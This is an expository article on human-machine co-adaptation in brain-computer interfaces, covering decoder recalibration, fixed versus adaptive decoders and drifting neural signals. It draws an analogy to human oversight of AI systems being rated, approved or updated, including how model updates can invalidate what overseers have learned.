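# Human-machine co-adaptation and the oversight of learning AI systems

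## Two learners in one loop

In human-machine co-adaptation, a person and a machine both change their behaviour in response to each other during use. Engineers have studied it most closely in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a device such as a cursor or a robotic arm, and in related interfaces that use muscle signals or body movement. A similar arrangement arises when a person supervises an AI system that its developers are still training or updating. An overseer is anyone who rates, approves, corrects or monitors the AI system's behaviour. The overseer's judgements change the system, while the overseer learns from its outputs what to expect and what to look out for.

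### A man and a cursor

In 2023 surgeons placed four small electrode arrays in the speech motor cortex of a 45-year-old man known in the research as T15. He had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively paralyses the muscles. He first tried to steer a computer cursor with his brain signals 39 days after the operation. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou et al., 2025) describes that session almost second by second.

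Every 10 milliseconds the system boiled the recordings from 256 electrodes down to a list of 512 numbers. A decoder, the algorithm that maps the user's signals to the device's action, turned that list into a cursor velocity:

$$v_t = \alpha v_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\, D f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the list of 512 numbers and $v_t$ is the velocity. The factor $\beta$ sets the overall speed. The factor $\alpha$, which was 0.9 that day, smooths the motion by carrying over nine tenths of the previous velocity. $D$ is a table of weights that held what the decoder had learned about this particular man. The decoder's counterpart on the human side of the loop is the encoder, the user's own mapping from intention to signal, which nobody can print out. When T15 wanted the cursor to go left, the encoder was whatever his brain did to produce the signal.

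The software refitted $D$ every two to three seconds while he practised. It assumed that he was trying to move towards the highlighted target, and it used linear regression to find the weights that best mapped his signals to that movement. For the first 25 seconds the computer moved the cursor while the decoder ran in the background. By then the decoder's average error in direction had fallen to 80 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing, and the computer began to hand over control. At 34 seconds the error was 60 degrees and T15 was steering alone. He reached his first target at 40 seconds.

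For the first 25 seconds only the machine could adapt to its partner, because T15 could not yet see how the decoder was interpreting his signals. As the computer handed over control, the two entered a closed loop, in which each side responds to the result of the other's action. It is hard to say how much of the later progress was his and how much was the decoder's, and this difficulty is general. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, observes that brain and decoder usually adapt together, which can speed up learning or destabilise the loop and makes it harder to credit an improvement to one side.

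T15's side of the loop kept changing over the following months. The researchers had asked him to imagine moving a mouse with his right hand, but he often described what he did as "intuition" or said "I have to use The Force". This self-report doesn't show which signals changed. His use of a speech decoder alongside the cursor is a firmer example. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed him through nearly two years of use at home. He began by voicing his words as best he could and later switched to mouthing them silently, because it took less effort. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In tests with prompted sentences, silent speech was somewhat less accurate, at 96.5 per cent of words against more than 99 per cent for voiced speech. T15 made this trade-off himself, rather than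 an engineer, and the decoder, which the software kept tuning in the background, had to adjust to it.

Engineers use the term recalibration for this refitting of the decoder to new data from the same user. It would be necessary even if users never learned anything, because the recorded signals drift. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (December 2025) points out that changes in neural activity accumulate until the decoder needs new data, and that users cannot use their device during recalibration. T15 recalibrated his first cursor decoder every day.

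### Why a good fit to recordings can steer badly

In open-loop fitting, the user imagines or attempts movements without seeing any decoded result, and the engineer fits the decoder to the recording afterwards. In closed-loop fitting, the user steers with the decoder while the software updates it. T15's first session began with 25 seconds of open-loop fitting, followed by a nine-second handover to the fully closed-loop phase.

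The decoder that best predicts the recordings often doesn't give the best control. In their review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023) report that decoders which are optimal on recorded data can bring minimal benefit in live use. A recording holds only the signals of someone who could not react to the decoder's output. In live use, the user sees the cursor veer off, pushes back, overshoots and corrects again, and these corrections produce signals that may not have been in the decoder's training data.

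The user's reaction also changes which errors matter. Suppose a decoder turns every intended direction 20 degrees clockwise. On recorded data it is wrong every time, but in live use the person sees the pattern and aims 20 degrees counterclockwise. The experiments that Dadarlat and colleagues review suggest that brains can counteract rotations of this kind within tens to hundreds of attempts. The user can't compensate this way for an error with no pattern, even if that error is smaller on average in the recording.

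Decoders can also learn patterns that exist only in the recording session. In *Brain control of bimanual movement enabled by recurrent neural networks*, Deo, Willett and colleagues (2024) worked with a man paralysed from the neck down who was learning to control two cursors at once. The training task had a fixed rhythm of preparing, moving and resting. Neural networks trained on it performed well on recorded data but poorly in live control, partly because they had learned the rhythm along with the movements. The team then broke up the rhythm by stretching, compressing and reordering the training data in time, and the man could steer both cursors using networks trained on the altered data.

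The usual remedy is to collect data while the user is steering. Schaeffer and Aksenova (2018), in *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces*, cite evidence that decoders calibrated during live control outperform those calibrated on open-loop data. Willett, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, typically began a session with an open-loop block for a first fit, then used blocks of assisted steering for a refit. They then froze the decoder and measured performance. The refit solves the original problem but creates a new one, because the user and the decoder are now learning from each other.

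### Three kinds of AI oversight

The first AI case is rating outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. In the common version, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

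$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and the wider the gap, the more likely raters are to prefer the higher-scoring one. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Raters can change too. Someone who has read a thousand answers has learned what a typical one looks like and may judge new answers against that. If the next batch of ratings covers the newly trained model's answers, the raters and the model form a slow feedback loop.

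T15 was doing something close to this. He marked each decoded sentence as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect, and the sentences he marked correct went into the decoder's training data. He knew his ratings would be used this way. But he had a large advantage over an RLHF rater because he knew what he had meant to say. A rater judging a legal argument or a long piece of code may not know what a correct one would look like.

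The second case is approving an agent's actions. An AI agent working on someone's computer may ask before it deletes a file or sends a message, and the person allows or refuses. After a few days the person knows which requests are routine and may read those less carefully. The machine's side can change through standing permissions ("always allow this"), notes the agent keeps between sessions, or later training on logs of what people approved. If none of these is in use, only the person is learning, and the case isn't co-adaptation. In Orange's *Co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, François Bourquin, an AI specialist at the telecoms company, describes the human side of a related case: developers who get code from AI tools so fast that they "barely have time to read it". This is one practitioner's unmeasured impression, but it identifies reading as the step at which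 such oversight could fail.

In the third case, a person supervises a product whose underlying model the developer replaces every few months. Between replacements the model's weights don't change, and the overseer develops a sense of where it goes wrong. When a new model arrives, some of that knowledge is out of date, and nothing indicates which part. The overseer's complaints may have influenced the new model, but only as a small part of the feedback from many users.

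T15's team also replaced his decoders, switching the speech decoder to a different architecture on day 600 and doing the same with the cursor decoder on day 654. Card and colleagues saw no temporary dip in speech decoding after the first swap, although they ran no formal comparison. They attribute the smooth change to speech decoding being nearly open-loop, because a speaker says the words and reads the result, with little chance to steer along the way. Most AI oversight is more like speech decoding than cursor control. An overseer sends a judgement and sees the result, sometimes much later, with no close equivalent to the moment-to-moment corrections that dominate cursor control.

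*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, already uses the word "co-adaptation" for AI systems. Tong describes a person's mental model of the AI changing as the person teaches it, while the AI's model of the person's goals changes as it learns. Tong presents this as a goal for designers, but in the three cases above it can happen even if no one designed it.

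The table compares the two situations part by part. One of its figures comes from a University of Washington experiment in which people steered a cursor by tensing their forearm muscles. Gillam (2026) describes the experiment for a general audience in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*.

| Part of the loop | BCI cursor user | AI overseer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Brain or muscle activity, sampled many times a second | Ratings, approvals, corrections, written instructions | **Weak.** The overseer sends far less, and sends it deliberately |
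| Decoder | A mapping fitted to one person | A training process and the model that comes out of it, usually fitted to many people | **Weak.** One overseer hardly moves it, and it has abilities that no overseer put there |
| Feedback | Cursor motion, visible almost at once | The agent's next action, or the outputs of a later model | Fair for approving actions. **Weak** for rating, since a rater may never see the resulting model |
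| Error | Gap between the cursor's path and a visible target | Gap between the output and what the overseer would endorse if fully informed | **Weak.** There is often no visible target |
| Update interval | 2–3 seconds in T15's calibration, 20 seconds in the muscle experiment | At once for saved permissions, often months for a new model | **Weak** for anything that involves retraining |

The mismatch in the error row probably weakens the analogy most. In a calibration task, the experimenter puts the target on the screen and so knows roughly what the user wants. Outside the task, even BCI researchers don't know this. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* addresses the problem with software that guesses the user's intended target from the cursor's movements, then retrains the decoder on those guesses. This can work because people steering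 a cursor are nearly always heading for something on the screen. An overseer's wishes have no such clearly defined set of candidates. Findings about how two learners affect each other's pace may therefore apply to AI better than findings about how accurately the pair ends up performing.

### What an engineer can set

Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023) point out in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* that engineers have direct control and full knowledge of only one of the two learners, the decoder. They can choose its starting weights, how often it updates and its adaptation rate, meaning how far it changes per update in response to a given error. They can influence the user only indirectly, through what the decoder does and what the user gets to see. That influence can be weak, as it was with T15, who in early sessions moved his head along with the cursor,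 a habit from years of using a head-operated mouse. When the researchers asked him to keep still, he found it too uncomfortable to do so while steering.

An AI developer has the same kind of control over the machine, choosing the training data, the size of the updates and the release date. "Full knowledge" applies less well to the developer. T15's first decoder was a table of about a thousand weights whose function was known, whereas a developer cannot tell from a large language model's weights what the model has learned from its raters.

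Even finding out what the human learner is doing is hard. The Washington team estimated each user's encoder by fitting a linear rule, window by window, from the situation on the screen to the muscle signals. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that this estimate depends both on how the person responds and on which situations the person meets, which the decoder helps determine. If the person's true response is curved, the slope of a straight line fitted to it depends on which part of the curve the data cover. A new decoder can then shift the estimate even though the person has learned nothing. The estimate can also miss real changes. Waggoner constructs a user whose responses change constantly, but the changes cancel out within each window, so the estimate is the same as for a user who never changes.

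The proof establishes that such a user is possible, but it doesn't show that the Washington participants were like that, and Waggoner accepts that the experiment measured how the pair behaved. One proposed fix is to add small random changes to the decoder, which would help separate the person's response from the effect of changed circumstances. AI oversight has the same ambiguity. If an overseer corrects an agent half as often after an update, the agent may be making fewer mistakes or the overseer may be missing more of them, and the correction log alone isn't enough to tell which.

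### Three questions and four positions

Three questions recur throughout the subject. The first is whether the human and machine converge, meaning that their joint behaviour approaches a state in which neither changes further. This depends partly on how fast each adapts. The second is whether they drift into a private protocol, a convention that works between one person and one machine but fails when either is replaced. The third is how large an adaptation burden a person can carry, meaning the time, effort and attention that go into learning and relearning a system.

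People who design these systems have given four main answers to the question of who should do the adapting:

1. Hold the machine still, so that the person can master something that doesn't move.
2. Make the machine adapt to the person, so that the person has as little as possible to learn.
3. Design both sides to adapt together, and use the machine's changes to guide what the person learns.
4. Treat the person and the machine as two players whose goals may differ, and choose the machine's goal and way of learning with an eye to the equilibrium they will reach, a joint state that neither has reason to leave and that need not be good for both.

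## The case for holding the machine still

Engineers who favour a fixed decoder want BCI users to be able to rely on it from one day to the next, as a violin student relies on the strings staying in the same place. Practice carries over only if the decoder stays the same. Improving the decoder may therefore also do some harm, because part of what the user has learned no longer applies.

### Learning to control one's own brain signals

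The idea goes back to experiments in operant conditioning, in which a researcher rewards an animal for some behaviour until the animal produces it reliably. In these experiments, the behaviour was brain activity. The researcher set a fixed rule linking the activity of certain neurons to something the animal could see or hear, and rewarded the animal for reaching a target. Because the machine did not adapt, any improvement had to come from the animal.

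Dadarlat and colleagues report that this works with single neurons, groups of neurons and local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many cells around an electrode. The cells don't have to be ones normally involved in movement. Rodents learned to control the pitch of a tone with neurons in the visual cortex as quickly and accurately as with neurons in the motor cortex. They could learn with the lights on or off, but the skill didn't carry over from one condition to the other. Animals failed to learn some tasks when they found out only whether they had succeeded, but could learn the same tasks with continuous feedback.

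People can learn this kind of control too. In one common method, they imagine a movement while scalp electrodes record their brain rhythms (electroencephalography, or EEG). With practice, they learn to strengthen or weaken a rhythm at will.

### Nineteen days with one decoder

These experiments left open whether a BCI skill could last. Researchers usually changed the decoder at the start of each session and recorded a somewhat different set of neurons each day, so their subjects may have been learning a new task each time. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, removed both sources of change. From the 75 to 100 neurons they could record each day in each of two macaques, they picked 15 in one monkey and 10 in the other that stayed stable for days or weeks. They fitted a linear decoder on the first day, while the monkey moved its arm,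 and then kept it fixed for up to 19 days.

With its arm restrained, each monkey had to move a cursor to the centre of the screen, hold it there briefly and then reach one of eight targets within ten seconds. Both monkeys improved with daily practice. The one whose cursor was controlled by 15 neurons levelled off after day 8. By then it no longer needed to warm up and was accurate from the first minutes of each session.

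The neurons also settled into a stable pattern. A neuron in the motor cortex tends to fire most for movement in one direction, called its preferred direction. These directions changed while the monkey was learning, but between days 9 and 19, 14 of the 15 neurons showed no significant change. Ganguly and Carmena call the stable pattern a cortical map and found that it stabilised at about the same pace as performance improved.

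The researchers then swapped in a new decoder, fitted in the same way to fresh arm movements. Two such decoders can predict the arm equally well while giving individual neurons different weights, so there is little reason to prefer either based on recordings alone. The monkeys did noticeably worse with the new decoder and recovered quickly when the researchers restored the old one. When the decoder was refitted every day, performance varied more and no stable map formed during the experiment.

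In another test, with 41 neurons, the researchers shuffled the weights of the fixed decoder so that it could no longer predict the arm's position. The monkey still got 94 per cent of trials right from day 3 to day 8. Learning a second decoder didn't make a monkey forget the first, either. One monkey practised with an old and a new decoder every day, with the colour of the targets showing which was in use. By the fourth day it was getting 97.5 and 99 per cent of trials right with the two decoders, and nine of its 15 neurons had different preferred directions under each. Changing the decoder therefore seems to do less harm if the user knows about the change and has time to practise.

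The skill was also fragile in another way, since accuracy fell by more than half when the researchers removed three neurons at random. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, asks how to measure a neuron's preferred direction when the neuron is itself driving the cursor. The answer affects how to interpret the map, but not the finding that the monkeys performed worse after a decoder swap.

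### What daily resets do to a person

Ganguly later worked with a paralysed person who had 128 electrocorticography (ECoG) electrodes on the surface of the brain. According to the study's abstract, which Inverse reprints, restarting the decoder from scratch each day worsened performance and led to "variable relearning". In UCSF's *First ‘Plug and Play’ Brain Prosthesis Demonstrated in Paralyzed Person* (2020), Ganguly compares these resets to making someone learn to ride a bike again and again.

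In the arrangement that worked, however, the software kept adapting the decoder during use and carried its weights over from one session to the next. The person's neural map consolidated during this adaptation, and only then could the decoder run without recalibration. In their review of the wider literature, Dadarlat and colleagues likewise report that completely retraining the decoder each day disrupts learning, whereas adapting it occasionally produces much the same signs of skill as keeping it fixed. The evidence against retraining from scratch is therefore much stronger than the evidence against gradual adaptation.

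### A racer who kept his old decoder

The Cybathlon is a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology, and one of its events is a video-game race that competitors steer with brain signals. In *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training for the Cybathlon*, Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues (2022) followed a 30-year-old man with an inherited nerve disease and severe weakness in his hands and feet. He turned left by imagining moving both hands, and right by imagining moving both feet. Imagining one straight after the other switched on the headlights. On some stretches he had to send nothing, because any command would slow him down.

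He began in May 2019 and trained about twice a week. The team first fitted his decoder on 2 May and recalibrated it four times by 9 July. Their rule was to recalibrate only if at least two of three things had happened: his brain patterns had shifted, accuracy had dropped below 75 per cent, or he said he was finding control difficult. Where they could, they kept the signal features that the old decoder had used. After 9 July they left the decoder unchanged until late October 2020.

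He averaged 243 seconds in his first 15 races, slightly over the competition's limit of 240, and 210 seconds in his last 15 races of 2019. Over the same period, the share of brain-signal samples that the decoder rejected as too uncertain fell by 17.8 per cent, and accuracy tended to rise. He won the 2019 event in September and then didn't use a BCI for a year.

When he came back on 15 September 2020, the team gave him the decoder from July 2019. His race times were about the same as before the break. Accuracy was 7.4 per cent higher, though a difference of that size could have been due to chance. Over his last 15 races of 2020 he averaged 174 seconds, and he won the 2020 event with a best time of 172 seconds, four seconds ahead of the runner-up.

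The team could credit the progress between the two recalibrations to the man, because the decoder hadn't changed. The final average is harder to credit to him alone, since it includes races after the October recalibration. The study also had only one participant, a Paralympic swimmer who was used to competing, and no comparison group. Tortora and colleagues point out that rival teams recalibrated often and most reported worse performances on the day, but those teams had different people and different systems. The study is good evidence that a BCI skill can survive a year without practice if the decoder stays fixed, but weak evidence that a fixed decoder beats an adaptive one.

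### Why co-adaptation might have nothing to add

None of these experiments compares the best possible fixed decoder with a good adaptive one. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, make that comparison mathematically. Their argument is short:

1. At any moment the user has some encoder $e$ and the machine has some decoder $d$. Together they produce an average error $E(e,d)$.
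2. Co-adaptation is a search through such pairs. The user changes $e$ to reduce the error, the machine changes $d$, and they carry on taking turns.
3. Wherever the search ends, it ends at one of the available pairs, so its error can't be lower than that of the best pair, $(e^*, d^*)$.
4. An engineer who can calculate $d^*$ in advance can install it on the first day and never change it. A user who learns it as well as possible will then reach the lowest error available.

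In symbols, if co-adaptation has reached the pair $(e_T, d_T)$ after $T$ updates, then

$$\min_e E(e,d^*) = \min_{e,d} E(e,d) \le E(e_T,d_T)$$

Co-adaptation can also get stuck. Suppose a person steers a cursor with hand movements, and the sensor picks up vertical movements clearly but sideways movements badly. In this invented example, the error is 4 when the person and the decoder both use sideways movements, 1 when both use vertical movements, and 10 when they don't match. The person starts with sideways movements because they feel natural, and the decoder adapts to them. They are now in a poor equilibrium, because if either changed alone, the error would rise from 4 to 10. A fixed vertical decoder would be harder to use at first, but the person would adapt to it and the error would fall to 1.

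The proof depends on several assumptions. The engineer has to know the user's goal, here minimising the average squared error, and both have to pursue it. The encoder has to be linear, with noise that the engineer can measure. The decoder is a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction from the previous estimate. The engineer also has to know which encoders the user could learn. Merel and colleagues represent this with a penalty on very strong signals and on activity patterns far from the user's usual ones. The user then has to find the best encoder for the decoder they have been given.

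The result depends heavily on this last assumption. It also concerns only where the pair ends up, and gives no guarantee about how long the person will take to get there or how unpleasant the first month will be. Merel and colleagues reply that adaptive decoders depend on similar assumptions, only less openly. That is fair, but an adaptive decoder, unlike a frozen one, can make up for some of the engineer's wrong guesses during use.

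They also ran an experiment with four able-bodied people. A camera tracked each person's body, software turned the movements into noisy artificial neural signals, and a decoder used these signals to move a cursor along a line. One decoder was fitted to the person's natural movements. The other was the calculated optimum, which often required an unnatural movement, such as raising the hands to send the cursor sideways. After a few minutes of exploration, people generally hit more targets with the calculated decoder. The main exception was a set-up in which two participants had happened to choose a good movement themselves. Because both decoders were fixed, the experiment shows that people can learn an odd but well-chosen decoder, but it doesn't test co-adaptation.

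Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, starts from different assumptions and finds a possible advantage for co-adaptation. Here the machine doesn't know what the user intends. The user's intentions come from a countable set, meaning one whose members could be numbered, like the letters on a keyboard. Rabadi then compares a co-adapting pair with a user who learns some particular fixed decoder. Co-adaptation does better with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

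$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t + \ell M_T \sqrt{2T\log\frac{2}{\delta}} < \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

The first sum is the total loss of the co-adapting pair over $T$ steps. The sum on the right is the lowest loss one could expect from a user with the fixed decoder. The middle term allows for chance and grows with $\ell$, which limits how much a single step can change the total, and with $M_T$, which measures how strongly events at one step influence later ones.

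The theorem shows only that if co-adaptation is ahead by more than luck would explain, it is probably ahead. It doesn't establish that any real system meets this condition, and Rabadi concedes that the right-hand side is generally unknown, though it might be possible to estimate.

The two results are compatible because Merel's compares co-adaptation with the best possible fixed decoder, while Rabadi's compares it with whichever fixed decoder the user has been given. Merel's proof is of little use to an engineer who can't calculate the best decoder. That calculation looks hopeless at present for an AI developer, who has no formula for what an overseer wants or can learn.

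### Keeping an overseer's knowledge valid

The case for stability in AI therefore has to rest on the overseer's knowledge of where the system goes wrong rather than on a proof. A developer can protect this knowledge by freezing a version, announcing changes, or designing each update so that what the overseer has learned still holds.

Freezing the model is the simplest approach. An overseer who stays on one version of a language model has something like the fixed decoder of a brain-computer interface (BCI), as long as the developer also doesn't change the model's instructions, memory or tools. The overseer may still learn less than a BCI user would, because it can take months to find out about a mistake, and some mistakes may never be discovered.

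The danger lies in updates, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed early on that an update can do harm even when it makes a program more accurate. In its example, a doctor uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95 per cent of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then releases a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts the program on the patients it is most likely to get wrong.

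To test this, they built a game in which online workers sorted objects with the help of an AI called Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or could have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average:

$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$$

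A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares, could accept only the correct answers and earn 3.2 cents a round.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. A worker with perfect knowledge of the new version could earn 3.4 cents a round, while one who accepted everything would earn only 1 cent. In this game, knowing where Marvin failed was worth far more than the extra accuracy. The results fit these payoffs. Teams did better when the update only removed errors. When it introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than teams whose Marvin hadn't improved, because the workers had to learn its weaknesses again.

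Bansal and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users know:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means that the updated model still gets right every case that the old one got right. They trained small prediction models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and found scores between 0.40 and 0.76 on data about reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital. Every retrained model performed better overall. Ordinary training does not take the previous version into account, so they added a penalty for errors on cases that the old model had got right. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one reduced it more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, improved this trade-off by fitting the penalty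 to individual users. The improvement averaged around 20 per cent but reached 300 per cent for some users.

These models gave yes-or-no answers that a researcher could mark. Compatibility is harder to define for a system that writes reports or runs software for hours. A developer can still check whether the new version passes the tests the old one passed, but new abilities bring new ways to fail, and an overseer can't learn about those from experience with the old version.

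Announcing an update warns people that their knowledge may be out of date. But *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites earlier findings that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. The researchers studied how to help people notice. Their 280 participants watched an agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds, the software used the corrections to pick a new policy (a rule for how the agent behaves) from a small set trained in advance. The researchers told participants that an update could make things worse. Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

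How well people chose between the policies depended heavily on which grid they watched. When an update was harmful overall, those who watched both policies on the grid where they had just made their corrections chose correctly only 42.0 per cent of the time. Those who watched a grid where the policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations. People who see their own correction working may feel well informed while missing the damage the update does elsewhere.

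A control group received only a text notice and moved to each new policy automatically. They finished with worse agents, but they couldn't reject an update, so the experiment doesn't show how useful a notice is by itself. The best demonstration used the grid with the biggest difference, and to find it the software needed a scoring rule for good behaviour, which few developers have. Without one, a developer can look for cases where two versions behave differently, but may not know which difference matters.

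### Drifting signals and frozen mistakes

The most obvious objection to a fixed decoder is signal drift. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* describes a participant, T11, who used an unchanged decoder in 15 sessions over 142 days. In the first three months the median error in direction was 26.8 degrees. After that it was 88.4 degrees, barely better than guessing. Ganguly and Carmena had avoided this problem by choosing neurons whose signals didn't drift, but a paralysed person who depends on the device can't count on having such neurons.

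How soon drift becomes a problem depends partly on the recording method. *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* used ECoG, and one of its decoders still worked after a two-month gap. The decoders were recalibrated only when the participant or the physiotherapists thought it necessary. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* reports three months without recalibration for a person with ALS.

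In *Adaptive LDA Classifier Enhances Real-Time Control of an EEG Brain–Computer Interface*, however, healthy volunteers who imagined speaking syllables did better with an adaptive decoder than with a fixed one. But they had only one session with each, and the benefits of a fixed decoder took days to appear in the monkeys.

A better answer to drift is to keep the relation between the user's intention and the cursor's movement fixed, because that is what the user learns. The user never sees the decoder's weights, and an engineer may have to change them to preserve that relation. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* takes this approach, using software that maps the new signals onto the old ones so that the original decoder keeps working. Automatic recalibration can serve the same purpose if it restores the old behaviour rather than replacing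 it with a better one.

A frozen language model's weights don't change, but the work people give it does. A more serious objection to freezing a model is that it can't be corrected, and correcting the system is a large part of an overseer's job. A model that gives dangerous medical advice still needs correcting, even if doctors know exactly when it will do so.

Under Bansal's definition, a fully compatible update keeps every right answer and can fix any number of wrong ones, so in principle a developer can correct a system without invalidating what its overseers have learned to trust. In practice the fix may break something else, and the developer has to decide whether it is worth the new errors. Fixing a dangerous fault usually is, and the developer can block the behaviour or withdraw the model while preparing the update. Small gains in average performance can wait for a scheduled release,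 when overseers have time to compare the two versions.

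## The case for making the machine adapt

Protecting what users have learned makes sense only if they had the time and strength to learn it. Madduri and colleagues report that learning a new interface can take hours or days of practice, depending on the signal it uses, and they expect people to abandon devices that require too much effort. More than 40 per cent of people with upper-limb prostheses give them up, partly because they are hard to use. Someone with ALS may not have months to spare or the energy to practise.

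Refitting the machine, by contrast, takes little time. Robin Marks of UC San Francisco describes a participant in Ganguly's research who had learned to pick up blocks and hold a cup to a water dispenser with a robotic arm. Months later his brain signals had drifted, but after a 15-minute "tune-up" he could still control the arm.

People also differ. Madduri and colleagues recount that in the 1940s, designers built aircraft cockpits around the average measurements of pilots, found that they fitted no individual pilot well, and solved the problem by making the cockpit adjustable. This is an argument against giving everyone the same decoder. It applies less to the monkeys' decoders, which Ganguly and Carmena fitted to each animal and then held fixed. But it is a good argument for making the machine do the fitting, especially when the user can't.

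### Guess, compare, update, repeat

The usual method is the closed-loop fitting that T15's software used, which *Advances in Neuroprosthetic Learning and Control* calls closed-loop decoder adaptation. The basic version has four steps:

1. Record the user's signals and the movement the decoder makes of them.
2. Guess what movement the user intended.
3. Compare the two and find parameters that would have brought them closer together.
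4. Move the decoder towards those parameters, let the user carry on steering, and start again.

Suppose the target is directly to the right, and the decoder sends the cursor off at 10 units a second, 30 degrees too high. A common guess keeps the speed and rotates the direction towards the target:

$$v_{\text{decoded}} = (8.7,\ 5.0) \qquad v_{\text{guess}} = (10,\ 0)$$

The software collects many such pairs and calculates new weights $\hat D$ that would have turned the recorded signals into the guessed velocities. It then blends these with the old weights:

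$$D_{\text{new}} = \rho D_{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)\hat D$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and a perfect fit, the same signals now send the cursor about 15 degrees too high, and another round halves the error again. The adaptation rate depends on $1-\rho$. The SmoothBatch method follows this pattern. In *Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control*, the software refitted the decoder on 60 to 90 seconds of data at a time and averaged the results smoothly. It also assumed that a user whose cursor was on the target wanted it to stop. The researchers trained the decoder this way at the start of each day, then froze it.

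The procedure depends on the guess in step 2, which assumes that the software has the right target, that the user is trying to reach it, and that they want to move straight towards it. These assumptions are reasonable during calibration, but they fail if the user is resting, taking a detour round a menu, or making an odd movement to see how the decoder responds. The software will then fit the decoder to an intention the user didn't have.

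In daily use nobody tells the software the target. As Gürel and Mehring (2012), in *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders*, remark, "otherwise one would not need a decoder". One alternative is to detect the brain's own response to noticing an error. Gürel and Mehring also propose using the user's effort. A person struggling with a badly fitted decoder keeps correcting it, which makes the control signals $u_t$ larger and more variable. Their software tries out different decoders and favours those with a low total over a recent period:

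$$J = \sum_t u_t^{\mathsf T}u_t$$

In simulation, software that adapted to its user kept a cursor accurate even as the user's signals changed. But the simulated user never stopped trying. A real person who gives up may also produce small signals, which the software could mistake for a sign of a good fit.

### Working out where the user was going

In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Guy Wilson and colleagues present a method for daily use that infers the user's target from the cursor's path. They divide the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and treat each of the 400 positions as a possible target. They represent the target as the hidden state in a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which a state that changes step by step is inferred from observations, here the cursor's position and velocity.

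The model assumes that in each 20-millisecond step the target stays put with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to any other position with equal probability. It also assumes that the cursor usually moves roughly towards the target, but allows for larger errors in direction when the cursor is close, because a small change in position then makes a big difference to the angle.

If the cursor wobbles but keeps heading right, targets on the right explain its path much better than targets on the left. After a few minutes of use, the software finds the most likely sequence of targets for the whole period, using later movements to interpret earlier ones. It then calculates a new decoder:

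$$\hat D = \arg\min_D \sum_t w_t\left\lVert(\hat H_t-p_t)-Df_t\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat H_t$ is the inferred target, $p_t$ is the cursor's position and $f_t$ is the list of neural signals. The weight $w_t$ is the square of the highest probability the model gives to any target at that moment, so the moments when the target is clearest count most.

Only one person, T5, tested this in a closed loop. He was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and 192 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. His signals drifted so much that, in five years of recordings, a decoder that was one or two weeks old typically had enough bias to make control almost impossible.

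The researchers trained T5's first decoder with known targets on day 0 and tested him on five more days, the last on day 28. The new method recalibrated its decoder using only inferred targets. They compared it with two baselines. The first kept the day-0 decoder's weights frozen and applied a running correction for bias. The second, factor-analysis stabilisation, mapped each day's signals back onto the patterns of day 0.

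The new method consistently beat both baselines, and its lead was largest when T5's signals had moved furthest from day 0. The frozen decoder took an average of 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.6 on day 28, apparently because his signals had drifted part of the way back. T5 still needed some calibration on each later day, relaxing for 30 seconds while the software corrected the bias.

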